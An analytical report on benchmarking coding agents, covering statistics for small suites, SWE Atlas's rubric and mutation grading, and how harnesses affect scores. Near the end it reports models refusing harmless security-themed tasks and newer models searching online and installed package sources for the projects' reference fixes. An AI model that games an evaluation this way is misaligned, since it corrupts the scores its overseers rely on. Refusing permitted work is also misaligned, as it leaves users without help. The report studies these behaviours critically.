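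Scores for each step should separate the new tests from the old ones. GPT-5.5 passed the new tests at 28.1% of SlopCodeBench's checkpoints but passed all the tests at only 14.8%, so it failed old tests at about half of the checkpoints where it passed the new ones. A score at the end is better for judging a finished product, because it doesn't penalize errors that the agent has since fixed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend one feature over two to ten stages, and the graders test both the individual stages and the whole feature.

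Old tests sometimes have to change too. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), one task includes the move to version 5.3 of the Lua programming language, which added a separate type for whole numbers and changed some numeric results as a consequence. From then on, the grader must check for the new results, while everything the release did not change must still work.

The evaluator also has to decide what to tell the agent about its mistakes. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent receives a report when it has failed a requirement and can then repair its code. This measures self-correction directly, whereas an agent in SWE-Maintain may not know that anything is wrong. On a real project the warning usually comes from the project's own tests, so an agent that wrote good tests at step two is more likely to notice at step six that it has broken something. SlopCodeBench,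 SWE-Maintain, SWE-Milestone and SWE-EVO don't grade the tests or documentation an agent leaves behind. An evaluator could grade the tests by running them on faulty code, and the documentation by giving it to a new agent that has to make the next change.

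## A small suite worked through, with five tasks and eleven models

Long project sequences and expert-written rubrics are expensive. A cheaper way to compare models is to write one small task for each kind of work and run every model on it once. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks* (Gunawan and Amien, 2026) did this with 11 models and five tasks, for a total of 55 runs. The models are now out of date (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the study is mainly useful for judging how much a suite of this size can show.

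### The tasks and the scores

All the models used the same harness, Zrb, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. Each run started in a fresh environment and had a limit of 30 minutes. A program then checked the result:

| Task | What the model had to do | What the checks covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixing | Stop an inventory program from overselling when several purchases arrive at once | Stock doesn't go below zero |
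| Feature | Add create, update and delete functions to a to-do list's web API | Responses and status codes |
| Refactoring | Split a data-processing script into separate stages and move its settings out of the logic | Separate stages, type hints, docstrings, and a report file as output |
| Copywriting | Write a launch post for a fictional automation tool, Zrb-Flow | Required keywords and valid formatting |
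| Research | Write a report on solid-state batteries | At least 200 words, three required topics, and references |

The bug is a race condition, a fault that depends on timing. If one item is left and two customers buy it at the same moment, both purchases can check the stock before either reduces it, and the stock falls to −1. The usual fix is a lock, which makes one purchase wait for the other.

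Each run earned 2 points for EXCELLENT, 1 for PASS (minor problems) or 0 for FAIL, so the maximum was 10. Gunawan and Amien list tool calls and costs for only six models:

| Model | Score | Average time per task | Average tool calls | Estimated cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 44.2 s | 3.8 | $0.0190 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 107.3 s | – | – |
| Deepseek-Chat | 10 | 306.3 s | 20.0 | $0.0021 |
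| GLM-4.7 | 10 | 355.1 s | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 33.0 s | 4.0 | $0.0125 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 85.2 s | 7.0 | $0.0350 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 155.3 s | 188.0 | $0.0235 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 732.1 s | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 51.0 s | 7.0 | $0.0007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 121.7 s | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 | 245.7 s | – | – |

The scores total 100 out of 110. Since there was only one FAIL, the other grades must be 46 EXCELLENT and 8 PASS. Every model passed the three coding tasks and the copywriting task, and ten of the eleven (90.9%) passed the research task. Gunawan and Amien conclude that coding tasks may be approaching saturation while research remains challenging.

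### The one failed run

Kimi-K2.5 was the model that failed, and its failure had little to do with research. It tried to start three web searches at once, but the harness joined the three tool names into one, and all three searches failed. Gunawan and Amien blame an incompatibility between the model and the harness, but they still count the run when they call research the hardest task. Kimi scored 8 points, so it must have earned full marks on the other four tasks.

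Anyone using Kimi with that version of Zrb might have had the same trouble, so the result is some evidence of how the two work together. To learn how well Kimi does research, the evaluator would have to fix the harness and repeat the run.

Even a genuine failure would be weak evidence with only eleven models. The usual 95% interval for a success rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ attempts is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

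For 10 out of 11 this gives 74% to 108%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. For 11 out of 11 the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to 100%, which wrongly implies that no model could ever fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults on a real benchmark with 20 questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

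The formula goes wrong because it estimates the noise from the observed rate. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, instead includes every true rate $p$ that could plausibly have produced the observed result:

$$|\hat p-p|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For eleven passes, $\hat p$ is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by $1-p$ gives $1-p\le3.84p/11$, so $p$ is at least 11/14.84, or 74%. The general solution, with $z=1.96$, is

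$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval is therefore about 62% to 98% for the research task and 74% to 100% for each coding task, so the intervals overlap heavily.

Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ. The same eleven models attempted both tasks, so a paired comparison is better. McNemar's test, which Arawjo recommends for pass-or-fail results, uses only the models that passed one task and failed the other. Only Kimi did so here, and if the tasks were equally hard, its one failure would have been equally likely on either. For the exact version of the test to give a p-value below 0.05, at least six models would have to fail the research task and pass the coding task, with none doing the reverse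 (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03).

Each model attempted only five tasks, and Arawjo's software, evalstats, gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. If a model passes all five tasks, the Wilson interval for its pass rate is 57% to 100%. Gunawan and Amien nevertheless report a "large" effect size of 1.03 between Deepseek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deepseek's five grades were all 2, and Gemini's were three 2s and two 1s (PASS). The means differ by 0.4, which looks large only because the grades hardly vary.

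More models wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that research has only one task. The interval of 62% to 98% describes how often models like these pass this battery task, and can't be used to predict how they would do on another research question. By comparison, *SWE-Compass* has 2,000 tasks of eight types, or an average of 250 per type. The claim about saturation has the same weakness, because the saturation of these three coding tasks doesn't mean that coding in general is saturated. GPT-5.2 passed the refactoring task here, but it resolved at most 41.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench ProMax.

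### Checking the 22-fold, 49-fold and 53-fold differences

In their abstract, Gunawan and Amien say that models with identical perfect scores differed 22-fold in time, 49-fold in tool use and 53-fold in estimated cost. None of these ratios compares two perfect scorers:

| Measure | Reported ratio | Models behind it, with scores | Ratio among perfect scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 22× | GPT-4o (9), Qwen3-VL (9) | 8× |
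| Tool calls | 49× | GPT-5.1 (10), Gemini 3 Flash (9) | 5× |
| Estimated cost | 53× | Gemini 2.5 Flash (8), GPT-5.2 (9) | 9× |

The 8-fold difference in time is between GPT-5.1 (44.2 seconds) and GLM-4.7 (355.1 seconds), and a gap that large still matters to a developer who is waiting. The other two ratios in the last column compare GPT-5.1 with Deepseek-Chat, because Gunawan and Amien list no tool counts or costs for the other two perfect scorers. The 22-fold difference is between two models that both scored 9.

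The tool ratio depends on one run. Gemini 3 Flash made 940 tool calls over its five tasks, 917 of them while fixing the bug and an average of fewer than six on each of the other four.

The cost ratio isn't based on measured costs. Gunawan and Amien multiplied the number of tool calls by an assumed number of tokens per call and the model's price. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 both averaged 7.0 calls, so the entire difference between them comes from the assumed cost of a call. (The rounded costs in the table give 50-fold.)

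Real costs don't rise in proportion to the number of calls. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input tokens account for most of an agent's cost, because the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, so later calls tend to use more tokens. Cutting tokens can even raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

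Gunawan and Amien also propose two efficiency ratios:

$$\text{tool efficiency}=\frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{average tool calls}},\qquad \text{time efficiency}=\frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{average duration}}$$

Ten of the eleven models had a success rate of 100%, so for them the ratios depend only on the number of calls or seconds. The ratios also count PASS the same as EXCELLENT. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a tool efficiency of 14% per call and Deepseek-Chat 5%, although Deepseek scored two points higher. The ratios would be more misleading on harder tasks. A model that solved half of them with one call each would get 50%, twice the ratio of a model that solved all of them with four calls each. The cost per solved task, calculated earlier for SWE-Bench ProMax, is easier to use, as long as the success rate appears next to it.

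### The run with 917 tool calls

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both got EXCELLENT for fixing the inventory bug. GPT-5.1 took 18.8 seconds and 3 tool calls, while Gemini took 625 seconds and 917 calls, about two-thirds of all the tool calls in the study. Gunawan and Amien use the Gemini run to define *loop inefficiency*, in which an agent repeats the same steps without recognizing that it has succeeded or failed. In one of its loops, Gemini went through the same four steps eight times, reading a file, replacing some text, running a command and writing a file.

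Their other category is *inference inefficiency*, in which the model needs few calls but generates its answer slowly. Qwen3-VL fixed the bug with 3 calls in 653 seconds. The distinction is useful because a limit on tool calls (they suggest 50) would stop a loop but wouldn't make Qwen any faster.

The evidence that Gemini was stuck in loops is weaker than it appears. Gunawan and Amien found five repeated sequences, each occurring five to eight times. If all five were four calls long, like the one they describe, they would account for at most 160 of the 917 calls. Elsewhere they describe the same run as thorough, with extensive testing. The timing is also odd, with Gemini averaging 0.7 seconds per call in this run and about 6.6 seconds on its other tasks. It may have made many calls at once, or the log may have counted some calls more than once. The full log might settle this, but the paper's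 link to the data has a placeholder where the account name should be.

Qwen could have been slow because it produced many tokens reasoning before each call, or because the service hosting it produced few tokens per second. Recording token counts would help separate the two.

There is better evidence for wasteful repetition in general. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For the same model and task, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and total token use differed by a factor of up to 30. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

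### Did more tool calls help?

Gunawan and Amien report no correlation between tool calls and success, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.077 (p = 0.575). They also calculated a Spearman coefficient of 0.428 (p = 0.001) but left it out of the abstract. "Success" here seems to mean the grade from 0 to 2, because a pass/fail measure with only one failure in 55 runs couldn't produce a Spearman coefficient that high.

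Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so the Gemini run, with 917 calls, can dominate it when the other 54 runs average about nine. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the runs, so the Gemini run would rank first in calls whether it made 917 or 60. By Spearman's measure, runs with more tool calls tended to get better grades.

Differences between the tasks could produce this correlation even if extra calls never improved an answer. A model can write a launch post with very few calls, and copywriting was also where grades varied most between PASS and EXCELLENT. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task is safer. When Bai and colleagues did this, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. Gunawan and Amien are right that more tool use doesn't guarantee a better result, but their claim of "no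 correlation" is a poor argument for it.

### What the writing and research checks measure

The copywriting checks don't measure whether the post is clear or engaging, although the task asked for an engaging tone. A list of the required keywords with a heading and an installation command could pass them. The most common fault, made by three models, was leaving out "K8s", short for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. This may explain three of the eight PASS grades in the whole study. If any of these models wrote "Kubernetes" in full, it lost a point for a choice many editors would prefer.

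The research checks have a similar weakness. They detect references without opening them, so a 200-word report with invented sources and the wrong companies could earn full marks. An EXCELLENT grade shows that the report has the expected parts. The checks can catch an empty file or a broken search tool, but they don't measure research synthesis.

The two tasks are also only loosely related to software engineering. The launch post is marketing, and its claims can't be checked against a program because Zrb-Flow doesn't exist. Writing about batteries requires searching and combining sources, but not working out whether a library's documentation applies to the version a team uses. Together these tasks make up 40% of the score, while the suite doesn't test models on writing tests or answering questions about a codebase.

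### A better suite on a small budget

Gunawan and Amien do well to include writing and research tasks, give every model the same harness, and report time and tool use as well as grades. The differences in speed are probably real. OpenAI's models averaged 54 seconds per task and the three open-weight models 444 seconds, which is too large a gap to blame on a few unlucky runs, though hosting may explain part of it. They also state most of the study's limits: one run per task, artificial tasks, only Python, uncontrolled model settings, approximate costs, no human baseline, and no Claude models because of the budget. They are less cautious in their recommendations, where they tell readers who can't compromise on quality to choose one of the four models with perfect scores, even though only a single PASS grade separates these from each of the next four.

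Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, show how much more a small budget can buy. They tested eight models on 21 tasks in one application built with Rails, a framework for web applications. Each model attempted each task three times with the same simple harness, and hidden tests graded the results. The 504 runs cost $491, a figure that comes from the runs themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna solved the task in 73% of its 63 runs for 91 cents in total, while Claude Opus 5 solved 92% for 132 times as much. Claude Fable 5 scored 90% but refused one task, worded like a security report, in all three runs. Kryukov and Petrov report the refusal separately and estimate that Fable would otherwise have reached about 95%. Gunawan and Amien could have treated Kimi's failed searches the same way.

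In a follow-up, Kryukov and Petrov published the full record of every run and warned readers to treat each score as 21 observations, not 63, because three attempts at one task aren't independent. Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. The Wilson interval for that score is 83% to 97% if every run counts separately, but about 73% to 98% if the three attempts at a task always had the same result, which would leave only 21 observations. The right interval is somewhere between these two.

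*Agents on Rails* covers only coding, but the same approach would work for a mixed suite. Five kinds of work, with 15 tasks of each kind, four models and three runs per task, would take 900 runs. At the *Agents on Rails* average of 97 cents a run, this would cost about $870, not counting the time to write the tasks. The repeats are worth paying for, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points even with 500 tasks.

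Even with fifteen tasks of each kind, the suite can detect only large differences between models. A model that reliably passes 12 of the 15 has a Wilson interval of 55% to 93% for its pass rate. Comparing two models task by task shows a difference more clearly than comparing their intervals, and testing fewer models would free money for more tasks.

The tasks also need changes. A README that a code change has made wrong could replace the launch post, and a choice between two databases could replace the battery report, with rubrics and source checks for grading. The inventory test needs to be stricter, because a program that resets negative stock to zero would pass a check for negative stock while still selling the same item twice. The test should check that the items sold and the items left add up to the starting stock, and it should run many times because a race condition may not show up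 on the first run.

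## SWE Atlas, a suite of three workflows in real repositories

Gunawan and Amien used one small task for each kind of work. SWE Atlas, a suite from the data company Scale AI, has at least 70 tasks for each, all in large open-source projects. Siegel wrote in *Can Coding Agents Become Engineers?* (2026) that Scale AI launched it in March 2026 to judge coding agents more like junior engineers, by how they investigate a system and explain what they find. The paper on the finished suite, *SWE Atlas*, appeared at the ICML 2026 conference.

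| Workflow | Tasks | What a passing answer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codebase questions | 124 | Meet every criterion in the rubric and leave the code unchanged |
| Test writing | 90 | List the new tests accurately, pass on working code, fail on broken code, and meet every required criterion |
| Refactoring | 70 | Break no tests, leave the test files alone, and meet every required criterion |

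Professional engineers wrote the 284 tasks for 18 repositories, along with a reference solution to each task that passes all the checks. Three experts then reviewed every task, and the team removed any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each remaining criterion.

### Questions that require running the program

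One question concerns k6, a program that tests how a website performs under large numbers of requests. A user reports that the first request shows a normal connection time but later ones show exactly zero, and that k6 sometimes records the start of a connection twice. The user suspects a fault in the timing code, but the later requests show zero because they reuse the first connection, and the double records appear because k6 can try two kinds of internet address at once. The rubric has a separate criterion for each explanation.

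Roughly a third of the questions are about how a system's parts fit together, and 30% are about the cause of confusing behaviour. Most of the rest are ones a new team member might ask, and 9% are about security. Many can't be answered well from the source code alone, so the agent has to run the program and observe it.

One question is why SimpleLogin, a service that hides users' email addresses, sometimes sends replies to the wrong person. The database allows two contacts to share a reply address, and the program picks whichever one it finds first. The reference answer demonstrates this, traces several replies to different users, and shows what happens to a reply that matches no contact. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two contacts with the same address, sent four test replies and recorded where each one went. It never tried an address with no match, so it failed the task and got a grade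 of zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the criteria, and it also got zero.

Some criteria require details that the user didn't explicitly ask for. In one task, the user asks what happens to alert checks in Grafana, a monitoring program, when the system is overloaded and a data source starts timing out. One of the 11 required criteria is that the answer describes how Grafana retries a failed check. An agent that watches the logs closely would probably notice the retries, but the user never mentions them, so an answer that covers every explicit request could still fail.

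### The mutation check

In a test-writing task, the program works but lacks tests for some important behaviour. For example, k6 can divide a fixed number of requests among simulated users, and one task asks for four tests of this feature. One of them has to confirm that when a simulated user becomes slow, the others take over some of its work. Grading takes five steps:

1. The agent submits its tests with a manifest, a list of every test it added.
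2. An LLM judge checks that the manifest is accurate.
3. The evaluator runs the listed tests on the working program, and they must pass.
4. The evaluator replaces the body of each function under test with a stub, which does nothing, returns a fixed value or raises an error. This change is called a mutation. The tests must now fail.
5. An LLM judge checks the tests against the rubric. Only the criteria about covering the right cases count towards the score. Others, such as whether the agent put the tests in the right folder and reused existing helper functions, are for analysis only.

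According to *SWE Atlas*, earlier benchmarks for test writing covered only Python and checked only whether a test reproduced a reported bug.

GPT-5.4 failed the mutation check on a task from paperless-ngx, a document manager that can collect documents from an email account. The mutation replaced the whole function that processes incoming mail with a stub that returns 0. GPT-5.4 had tested messages the user has already read, which the function should ignore, returning 0 and leaving the mailbox unchanged. The stub does the same, so the test passed on the broken program too. The reference tests use cases where the function should have a visible effect, such as deleting two of the three messages in a mailbox.

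GPT-5.4's test still has some value, because it would catch a faulty version that imported every old message again. The *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for test writing requires every listed test to fail after the mutation, which penalizes tests that check what a program should leave alone. Yet *SWE Atlas* criticizes agents for rarely writing such tests. An agent can get around the requirement by putting one read and one unread message in the same test, but it doesn't know what the mutation will be.

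The rule also gives agents a reason to write few tests. If each test has a 95% chance of behaving as required, all of them do so in 77% of cases with five tests (0.95⁵) and in 46% with fifteen. Models that wrote more tests failed the mutation check more often, and GPT-5.4, the best model when all used the same harness, wrote the fewest. Scale AI takes this as a sign that better models write more precise tests, but part of the pattern would appear even if every model's individual tests were equally good.

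Passing the mutation check is weak evidence that the tests would catch a realistic bug. If a stub raises an error, almost any test that calls the function will fail. The earlier shipping-cost test, which accepts any number, would pass this check. The paper calls the check a coarse but necessary signal and suggests that future versions include subtler faults.

### Refactorings that leave the old code behind

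The refactoring tasks use a rubric to check code structure, while CodeTaste uses static rules and SWE-Bench ProMax relies on tests alone. In 64% of the tasks, the instruction gives the names and inputs of the new functions so that hidden tests can call them.

Another k6 task shows why both checks are useful. The program ran its main script in two steps, `SetMain` and `RunMain`, and the agent had to replace them with one function, `RunSourceData`. A second call for the same script should return the stored result of the first. The agent also had to remove `SetMain` and the two variables it used. Claude Opus 4.7 did all of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but removed nothing, which violates the rubric. Its version also ran the script again on every call, and a hidden test caught that fault in all three attempts.

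Tests alone would have made the models look much better. With the simple mini-SWE-agent harness, each of the eight models compared passed the tests on 60–80% of the refactorings, but their pass rates on the required criteria were about 15 to 40 points lower. The gap was smaller for test writing, at 10 to 15 points between the mutation check and the rubric. On the refactoring leaderboard of *SWE Atlas*, the test pass rates were close together, while the rubric pass rates ranged from below 35% for weaker models to 55% for stronger ones.

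### Results in May 2026

The researchers ran each model three times on every task. These are the results with each company's own harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Model | All tasks, per attempt | Passed all three attempts | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
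| GPT-5.3 Codex | 37.4% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.6% | 14.4% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |

The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 24.0% with mini-SWE-agent.

GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.7 is too small to mean much. The paper gives a margin of error of ±3.3 points for each score, but it treats all 852 attempts (three at each of 284 tasks) as independent, so the true margin could be as wide as ±5.8 points.

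Different models tended to fail the questions for different reasons. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify the top models' failed criteria by cause. GPT models usually ran experiments but left parts of the question unanswered, as in the SimpleLogin case. The most common problem for Claude models, accounting for 46% of their failed criteria, was explaining the code without running it, even when the question required evidence from a live run.

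When writing tests, agents covered normal cases and checked too little of the result. They sometimes misunderstood the code and so tested a different situation from the one requested. Claude Opus 4.6 often created a new test file when a suitable one already existed, which doesn't lower the score but would annoy a maintainer.

In refactoring, agents missed places that used the old code, forgot to delete it, or dropped the handling of an unusual case when merging two versions. Larger refactorings were generally harder, although scores rose slightly on those above 571 lines, many of which were mass renames. Moving code to a better place was the easiest type of refactoring, with success rates of 57–67% for four leading systems. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 succeeded on about half of the tasks that involved splitting up a large piece of code, compared with 34% for older models.

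Results also varied with the programming language. GPT-5.4 passed 51.6% of attempts on Python tasks and 17.5% on the 38 tasks in C and C++. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for a team that works in C.

Better results generally cost more. On the questions and test-writing tasks together, Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.35 per task and passed about 15%, while GPT-5.4 cost $1.90 and passed about 40%. Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost less per passed task, roughly $2.30 compared with $4.75, but this saves money only if someone can tell which of its answers are right.

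### How one missed criterion fails an answer

All-or-nothing grading makes these scores look low. If an answer has a probability *q* of meeting each of *m* required criteria, and the criteria are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is

$$P(\text{pass})=q^m$$

With 12 criteria and a 93% chance (*q*) of meeting each, the pass rate is 0.93¹², or about 42%. The average answer would meet more than 11 of the 12 criteria, but most answers would fail. Raising *q* from 93% to 97% would raise the pass rate to 69%.

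The criteria in a real rubric aren't independent. An agent that never gets the program running will miss every criterion that depends on a live run, so failures cluster in the same answers. For a given average share of criteria met, this clustering raises the share of answers that meet them all. In the extreme case, where each answer meets either all the criteria or none, the pass rate would equal the average, 93%. A pass rate of 42% could therefore come from many different averages, and SWE Atlas would be easier to interpret if its leaderboards also showed the average share of criteria met.

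Whether the strict rule is fair depends on the criteria. A refactoring that deletes a feature should fail, however tidy the rest is. But a bug explanation that gets ten points right and omits the eleventh is still useful to an engineer, who can ask a follow-up question. Artificial Analysis, which includes the questions in its index, gave partial credit at first and switched to all-or-nothing scoring in July 2026, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

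Strict grading also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a 12-criterion question passes only 78% of the time (0.98¹²). Claude Opus 4.5 agreed well with people on 200 test verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). When it graded the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria. That shows it is consistent, but it could still have repeated the same mistakes. Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria for the questions to get more consistent verdicts, and takes five votes from a different judge, GPT-6 Luna.

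On the *SWE Atlas* question-answering leaderboard, models with longer answers tended to score higher, as with research reports. The strongest models in the original tests wrote more than 1,200 words per answer. Length may not be the cause of the higher scores, since better investigations also produce more to report.

### Succeeding on every attempt

GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of its attempts but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks. The second figure is pass^3, or pass^k with *k* = 3. An evaluator who makes *n* attempts at a task and counts *c* successes can estimate pass^k for that task in the same way as pass@k, by asking how often a random set of *k* attempts would contain only successes:

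$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%, while pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. SWE Atlas has three attempts per task and uses *k* = 3, so a task scores 1 if all three attempts succeed and 0 otherwise.

If GPT-5.4 had the same 43.5% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would pass all three attempts on about 8% of tasks (0.435³). The actual figure is more than three times as high because GPT-5.4 passes some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. If it either always passed or always failed each task, pass^3 would equal the 43.5% average.

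The two published figures also limit how many tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.30 successes per task in three attempts (3 × 0.435). The tasks it always passed account for 0.88 of that (3 × 0.292), leaving about 0.43 for tasks it passed once or twice. Those tasks therefore make up between 21% of the suite (if it passed each twice) and 43% (if it passed each once). Including the 29.2% it always passed, GPT-5.4 passed 51–72% of the tasks at least once, so it failed at least 28% every time.

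Rerunning the agent can help with tasks it passes only some of the time, but probably not with tasks it always fails. It is also less useful for codebase questions, because a wrong explanation of a bug may look just as convincing as a correct one. Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on a single attempt was more than six points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the two models passed all three attempts at nearly the same rate (14.4% and 13.9%).

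Siegel's *SWE Atlas is Complete* (2026) makes the inconsistency sound larger by saying that models are two to three times more likely to succeed on one attempt than on all three. That ratio compares passing at least one of three attempts with passing all three. GPT-5.4 is about 1.5 times as likely to pass a single attempt as to pass all three.

### The latest leaderboards

Scores have risen a good deal since May. The newest refactoring results come from the top three on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, and the others from the separate pages for each workflow. All of these models ran in their companies' own harnesses:

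| Model | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2% | 62.2% | not in the top three |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.0% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The margins of error are about ±5 points for questions, ±5 to 6 for test writing and ±6 to 7 for refactoring, even if all attempts are independent. The top three are therefore too close to rank on questions or refactoring. Fable 5.1's 16-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on test writing is much clearer. The full tables for questions and test writing don't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

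All three workflows are still far from saturation, whereas Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison is a little unfair, because SWE-Bench Pro tasks have no rubric and their instructions specify much more of what the agent should do. In the May results, refactoring scores would have been 60–80% if only tests had counted.

Siegel reports even faster progress for Anthropic's Opus models between August 2025 and April 2026, with scores on questions rising from about 17% to 49%. These figures come from a subset of 30 tasks per workflow. Opus 4.7, the last model in the series, scored 40.3% on all 124 questions, so the subset seems easier than the full set. But every model attempted the same 30 tasks, so the rise is too large to be an accident of the sample.

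### The same model in different harnesses

The model developers' own harnesses usually gave higher scores than mini-SWE-agent, which only lets the model run shell commands. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% with Codex and 38.0% with mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.7 scored 41.9% with its developer's harness and 38.9% with mini-SWE-agent, so it ranked above GPT-5.4 only when both used the same harness. The two models were less than two points apart in both comparisons.

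A model's overall score can hide larger differences between agent scaffolds on individual workflows when those differences go in opposite directions. Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher on refactoring with Claude Code than with mini-SWE-agent (48.6% vs. 38.6%) but about 5 points lower on test writing (38.5% vs. 43.3%). The paper doesn't explain the reversal, and with only 90 test-writing tasks, it could be due to chance.

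Models may generally score higher in their own harnesses partly because they explore more there. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in theirs. Claude Code also lets a model send sub-agents to investigate different parts of a codebase in parallel. Opus 4.6 used at least one sub-agent in 96% of its attempts at the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar tool but used it in only about 1%. Nobody ran the same harness with sub-agents switched off, so their contribution is unknown.

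Limits on steps and time can also affect scores. In July 2026 Scale AI raised the limit for newer models in mini-SWE-agent from 250 steps to 500, which makes their scores hard to compare with those of older models. Mercor, another company that sells expert-made training data, ran the same questions with mini-SWE-agent and the same judge as Scale AI. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* gives its limits as 250 steps and one hour, while the original SWE Atlas runs had six hours. In Mercor's runs Opus 5 scored 50.3%, 13 points below its result with Claude Code on Scale AI's leaderboard, and Fable 5.1 scored 43.3%, nearly 17 points below. Anyone comparing scores across the two tables would be comparing harnesses and time limits as much as models.

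### Refusals that count as failures

Fable 5 scored 39.0% on the questions, well below the earlier Opus 4.8's 57.3%. Scale AI notes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused unusually often because the tasks triggered their security filters. It considers the requests harmless and scores each refusal as zero because a real user would also get no answer.

Only 9% of the questions are about security. If Fable 5 had refused all of those and nothing else, it would have lost at most 9 points, half its gap to Opus 4.8. It must either have refused other questions too or done worse on the ones it answered. It is plausible that it refused other questions, because some of the repositories are themselves security tools. TruffleHog, for instance, searches code for leaked passwords, so even a basic question about how it works may trigger a filter.

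Scale AI doesn't publish the number of refusals, so readers can't tell how much of the 21-point rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from better answers and how much from fewer refusals. The leaderboard marks Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with the same asterisk as Fable 5, which suggests they refused some tasks too.

If a company's safety filter stops an attempt, Artificial Analysis repeats it up to ten times before recording a zero. If the model itself refuses, it records a zero without retrying. Some agents respond to a refusal by passing the task to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis grades that answer as usual. It also publishes the share of blocked attempts, which is the most that refusals can have lowered the score. For example, a model that scores 39% with 20% of its attempts blocked would have scored at most 59% without the blocks, and about 49% if it had done as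 well on the blocked tasks as on the others (0.39/0.80).

Whether refusals should count toward the score depends on the reader. A team choosing a tool wants them included, at least if its own work resembles the tasks, while a researcher tracking what models can do needs a score that excludes them.

### Looked-up and remembered solutions

The refactoring tasks come from changes that the projects made, so their solutions are public. Scale AI deleted each repository's history to keep agents from finding later versions there, but its harness needed an internet connection, so agents could still look for solutions online. The researchers searched the logs of the original experiments for agents that had looked up a solution. They found this only in the runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on 4 of 210 attempts, all of which failed.

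Newer models looked for the projects' own fixes more often. According to the July 2026 note on the test-writing leaderboard, models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to search for these fixes online. When the local history didn't help, some searched the source files of installed software packages, which can contain a later version of the same code. Scale AI then changed the dataset to remove these opportunities. It hasn't said how many passes depended on a lookup or which scores date from before the change, so comparisons between older and newer entries are less reliable.

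A model may also remember a solution from its training. To check for this, the researchers compared the agents' passing solutions with the reference solutions using Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines that two solutions share divided by the number that appear in either. For refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11.

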